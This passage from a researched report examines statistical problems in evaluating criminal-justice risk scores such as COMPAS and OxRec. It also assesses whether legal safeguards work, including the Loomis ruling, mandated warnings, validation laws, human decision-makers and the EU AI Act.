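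Decisions can also change who appears in the data. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) notes that people in the Dane County bail trial entered it again each time police rearrested them. If seeing a score led a commissioner to make a decision that affected a defendant's chance of rearrest, the score would also affect how many later cases that defendant contributed. Analysing only first cases avoids this problem, but the results may not hold for people who return repeatedly. In the trial, rearrest rates were about the same with and without the PSA, so there is no sign that providing it changed the trial population much.

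### Remedies and their costs

Analysts can estimate a defendant's risk under each possible decision, instead of predicting one risk from whatever happened to past defendants. A judge might then learn that a man has a 40% risk on ordinary probation and a 30% risk with treatment. Imai and colleagues made such estimates for release and cash bail in Utah. Because the method requires all the information that influenced the judges, they used a language model to convert the arresting officers' written statements into numbers that they could adjust for statistically. To apply the method to sentencing, analysts would also need a record of what the judge learned at the hearing from the defendant's manner, the victim and the lawyers.

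Analysts can make fewer assumptions if they accept a range instead of a single estimate. In the example of the defendants with jobs, 20 of the 50 released people reoffended and the other 50 outcomes are unknown, so the rate for all 100 must be between 20% and 70%. If analysts assume that the people in prison were at least as risky as those released, the range narrows to 40–70%, which includes the true figure of 60%. A range this wide may be of little use to a judge, but an analyst who used it would not lower the estimate to 40% with false confidence.

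Valdrighi and colleagues also use ranges, which they narrow by assuming that people with similar characteristics have similar risks, but analysts cannot learn how similar from accepted cases alone. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) discusses filling in the missing outcomes instead, and says that identifying the uncertain ones requires expert knowledge of the field.

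Analysts can also estimate some of the missing outcomes from lenient judges' cases, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail, without changing anyone's sentence. But this works only if cases are assigned to judges almost at random and there are many judges with different sentencing habits. Even the most lenient judge imprisons some people, so analysts must still guess about the riskiest defendants. Mueller-Smith's objections apply here too, because a lenient judge may also impose different fines or conditions of probation.

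A court can test whether showing judges the score changes measured recidivism by withholding it in a random share of cases, as Dane County did. Staff would still calculate every score, and analysts would compare measured recidivism among people with the same score whose judges did and did not see it. If people with high scores were rearrested more often when the judge saw the score, the judge's response to it would be making the prediction look more accurate.

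A trial that withholds the score in some cases needs a large court system if the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35%, researchers would need about 330 people in each group. For a rise of 0.6 percentage points, they would need about 80,000 in each group. If the score is useful, withholding it also deprives defendants and the public of its benefit. Raji and Liu argue that judges may also respond differently when they see scores in only some cases. Withholding the score also does not reveal how people would have behaved if the judge had decided differently, which Ben-Michael and colleagues could not observe in Dane County either.

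Releasing some high scorers at random would fill that gap most directly. Valdrighi and colleagues do this with a small set of loan applicants accepted at random, but a lender risks only money. A court that released people by lottery would expose the public to avoidable crimes and treat defendants differently for reasons unrelated to their cases. A lottery might be defensible for people near the cutoff, where judges already disagree about release, but it would provide no information about the defendants whom nearly every judge imprisons.

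## Do the safeguards that courts and legislatures require work?

Few of the safeguards that courts and legislatures require for risk scores are backed by evidence that they work. Some limit how a judge may use a score. Others require a written warning, proof that the tool is valid, or a human decision-maker. These safeguards address different failures, so a court that relies on one may still be exposed to the failures that the others address.

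### Limits on use and the right to object

Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whose judge cited a COMPAS score, asked for a new sentence, arguing that he could not check the tool's secret formula, that the score described a group rather than him, and that the tool took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) and upheld his sentence of six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

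A Wisconsin judge may consider a COMPAS score, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score may help the judge decide whether a defendant can be safely supervised in the community, as long as it is not the deciding factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to apply. If a judge decides, partly because of the score, that supervision would be unsafe, the usual alternative is prison, so the score has influenced the decision to imprison. The judge's other reasons may not be independent of the score. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so a judge with a high-scoring defendant can nearly always point to a bad record as well. Loomis's judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk tools.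 Loomis's COMPAS answers included 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, so the judge counted some of the same facts twice.

The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices accepted that he had given it little or no weight. An appeal court has no way to check this, though it may be true, since most bail decisions in Dane County matched the tool's recommendation even when nobody printed it for the judge.

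The justices also thought Loomis had a fair chance to dispute the score, because the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record. A defendant can spot a wrong arrest count in such a list, but he can't tell from it whether COMPAS weighted his answers correctly. The two sides in the case disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. A defendant also has no reason to report an error that lowers his score. In San Francisco, such an error made a man look low-risk before he committed a murder.

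Indiana's Supreme Court had been more welcoming in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), a case about the LSI-R and a test for substance abuse. It encouraged judges to use such tools, but said they should not treat a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or use it to determine the total length of a sentence. They may use it to help decide whether to suspend the sentence or what treatment to order. The *Loomis* decision also lets judges use a score when they consider suspending a sentence or diverting a low-risk offender from prison, which is hard to reconcile with its rule against using scores to decide whether to imprison someone.

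Virginia offers the best evidence on whether judges follow limits like these. Its nonviolent form could only recommend leniency, yet incarceration did not fall. This is apparently because judges took an empty recommendation box to mean high risk, although the form was not meant to be used that way.

### Written warnings

Under the Loomis decision, any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score must list the limits on its use. It should also give judges five cautions:

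- The tool's owner has kept the weights secret.
- Scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool labels too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation on Wisconsin's population.
- The developers intended the tool for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

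Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. Evidence from other states was mixed. A New York study found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review in California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study there found that it met the conventional standard for predicting reoffending in general but not for predicting violence. A defence expert testified that judges did not know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The justices responded by making sure judges knew that local evidence was missing, but they did not require the state to produce it.

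Loomis's presentence report already carried a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. But the prosecutor urged the judge to use the score in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited it when he ruled out probation.

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested Wisconsin's warnings in an experiment with 878 American lay people who had jury experience. Participants assessed fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed their estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions about bail. The warnings also didn't make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Putting the warnings in plainer language and adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made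 essentially no difference.

People often change their risk estimate without changing their decision. For example, a participant who refuses bail above a 40% risk will still refuse it after lowering an estimate from 70% to 60%. Judges sentencing real defendants might respond differently from lay people deciding hypothetical bail cases, but the experiment provides no evidence that the warnings would improve decisions in court.

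The wording of the warnings may be part of the problem. A judge who reads that nobody has validated a tool locally doesn't know whether its scores are too high or too low, since the same warning appears beside accurate and inaccurate scores. The judge would learn more from knowing how many local people with the same score reoffended. Idaho comes closer to providing this. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Idaho's presentence reports for people going to prison, and for some on probation, must give current reoffending rates for low-, moderate- and high-risk offenders.

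Faddoul and colleagues propose a different kind of warning for bail decisions. Their "Handoff Tree" attaches an error rate to every prediction and leaves the decision to the judge when the uncertainty is too high. The error rates would at least show the judge which predictions to doubt more, but calculating them would require local data.

### Proof that a tool is valid

Canada's Supreme Court demanded research into the accuracy of risk tools in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), though the case concerned prison decisions, not sentencing. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five tools, including the Static-99, that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. By statute, the service must take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The majority held that the service had broken this duty because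 it had long known of concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people, but kept using them without investigating.

The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. To keep using the tools, the service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and by how much. Depending on the results, it might have to change the tools or stop using them for that group.

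This ruling goes further than Loomis, because it makes the prison service responsible for providing the missing evidence. But the court only declared that the service had broken the law. It set no minimum standard of accuracy, so what counts as proof is still open to dispute. For example, researchers have found that the Static-99 ranks Indigenous men by risk about as well as it ranks other men, but that does not show that its predicted percentages are right for both groups.

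American statutes often require a "validated" tool without saying where, when or on whom it must have been tested. According to the Wisconsin justices, Ohio's law told the state's corrections department to choose a single validated tool for uses that include sentencing. The community supervision form from Ohio's system later had an AUC of only 0.59 in Indiana. An Indiana court could still truthfully call the form validated, because researchers had tested it in both states.

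A stricter rule can disqualify most of the tools in use. In 2018 California passed a bail law, Senate Bill 10, that required counties to use a validated tool. According to Faddoul and colleagues, validation under this law meant identifying and reducing any implicit bias. The body that oversees California's courts worried that only the Public Safety Assessment would qualify. In a 2015 survey, 38% of the state's counties with pretrial services used a tool from Ohio, 36% used one from Virginia, and only 9% used locally validated tools. Voters rejected the law in a 2020 referendum before it took effect, so the requirement's effect on bail decisions was never tested.

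A useful validation law would name the population, require calibration results for each main group, and state what happens if the tool fails. Pennsylvania at least sets a schedule by requiring its commission to revalidate the state's tool every three years.

### A human decision

Virginia passed a law in 2025 that requires a judge or other responsible official to make every decision about bail, sentencing, probation and parole. An AI-based tool may supply a recommendation or prediction, and defendants can challenge it in the ways the law already allows. The statute rules out fully automated sentencing, which was not a problem with Virginia's forms because judges already made the decisions and often rejected the recommendations.

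Whether people catch errors in a risk score depends on what they can see. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could check much of the data behind a faulty score, but Dutch probation staff saw only OxRec's result. The Dutch staff disagreed with that result in 22% of cases, about twice the rate that Wisconsin's corrections department expects with COMPAS. Yet nobody traced the disagreements to the faults in the software.

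Showing staff the calculation may not be enough. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the Dutch software does display the points for each answer on the three sexual-offence scales, but staff agreed with those scales slightly more often than with OxRec. This comparison is weak evidence because the scales and OxRec cover different people. Seeing every point lets a worker judge whether the total is plausible, but not whether it is well calibrated.

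### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling (the automated use of personal characteristics to assess someone) to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Act classifies other AI systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending as high-risk. Their providers and users have duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

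According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, OxRec seems at first to fall under the ban because it predicts offending from personal characteristics. The Inspectorate classes it as high-risk instead, because a probation worker makes the final assessment using other information too. The same inspection raised doubts about how meaningful the worker's involvement was, even though OxRec's exemption from the ban depends on it.

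The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as this one (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Public authorities have longer for systems they already use. In February 2026, before the postponement, the Inspectorate said that the probation service would have to meet most of the requirements for OxRec from 2 August 2030, twelve years after it began using the tool.

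The Act can apply sooner to an older system if its design changes significantly. Retraining OxRec on Dutch data, as the Inspectorate recommends, might count as such a change. An agency could then have a reason to delay an improvement, since making it would bring the Act's duties into effect sooner.

### Does a simple formula count as AI?

All of this assumes that OxRec is an AI system. The Dutch probation service argued that it isn't, because it doesn't keep learning while in use. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), consider that argument weak. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, and most machine-learning systems now in use don't adapt.

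The definition does require that a system can "infer" how to produce its predictions, and whether OxRec can is harder to settle. The Inspectorate says it can, because a computer derived OxRec's weights from data on past prisoners. The European Commission's guidelines exclude very simple predictions from the definition, such as estimating tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but Bijlsma and colleagues doubt that this exception covers OxRec, because no such rule of thumb could reproduce a prediction that combines many facts.

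They take another objection more seriously. OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method in which researchers choose the predictors and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can identify young people with many convictions as a separate risk group without researchers specifying that combination. But computer scientists also call some methods that only estimate weights machine learning, including one common in spam filters. Whether people call a method statistics or machine learning seems to depend partly on their field.

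The Inspectorate's distinction between OxRec and the sexual-offence scales is also open to dispute. It says those scales are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues reply that the scales rest on statistical research too, and that the exception for rules written by people seems intended for simple software such as database filters. The Act does not apply if staff fill in a form on paper, because it covers only machine-based systems.

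A broad definition would bring everyday statistics in medicine, education and lending closer to falling under the Act, while a narrow one could exclude tools that affect people's liberty, which the Act was specifically meant to regulate. Bijlsma and colleagues leave the choice to the EU's Court of Justice because the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

The dispute is a poor guide to which risk tools need safeguards. The OxRec faults occurred in a simple published formula, and a programmer could just as easily enter the wrong points for a paper form. Two of the three sexual-offence scales have never been validated in the Netherlands. The probation service's software also lacks the combined score that the scales' manuals require when staff use several of them together. On the Inspectorate's reading, the Act would not require anyone to fix either problem.

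### Which safeguards would have caught known failures?

General warnings probably would not have helped judges catch any of the failures below, because the warnings do not say how large an error is or which cases it affects.

| Failure | Local validation | A human decision-maker | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Static-99 predicted 190 sexual reoffenders for every 100 whom police arrested in one US state | Yes, if it measures calibration | Unlikely | Comparing predicted and actual rates |
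| The STRONG-R ranked people less accurately in Tennessee than in Washington | Yes, if it includes a local model | Unlikely | Testing both on the same people |
| Dutch software swapped two OxRec formulas | Only with the software's own scores, checked separately for each group | Did not catch it | Comparing the software with hand calculations |
| A data-entry error made a San Francisco defendant look low-risk | Unlikely | Possibly, with the full record | A second person checking the entries |
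| Virginia judges apparently read an empty box as high risk | No | No, since the judges made the mistake | Tracking sentences after adoption |
| Pennsylvania judges ignored the notation | No | No | Recording how often judges act on it |

Local validation is the most useful safeguard that legislatures already require, because it would have revealed the prediction errors. But even a careful validation study can miss faults in the software, as in the Netherlands, or in how judges use the scores.

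Independent inspection worked best of the safeguards in the Dutch case. Within seven months of starting to investigate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid had warned the service about faults that the service had missed for seven years. It also found that the service had ignored a requirement in European data protection law to assess the privacy risks of profiling tools. The service had no such assessment for its four risk tools, and an assessment of its advisory work as a whole did not mention algorithms. A legal duty like this does little good if nobody checks whether agencies comply.

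The Inspectorate could check the software's calculations because OxRec's developers had published the formulas. An inspector in Wisconsin could compare COMPAS scores with local reoffending, but could check the calculations only if the tool's owner disclosed the weights.
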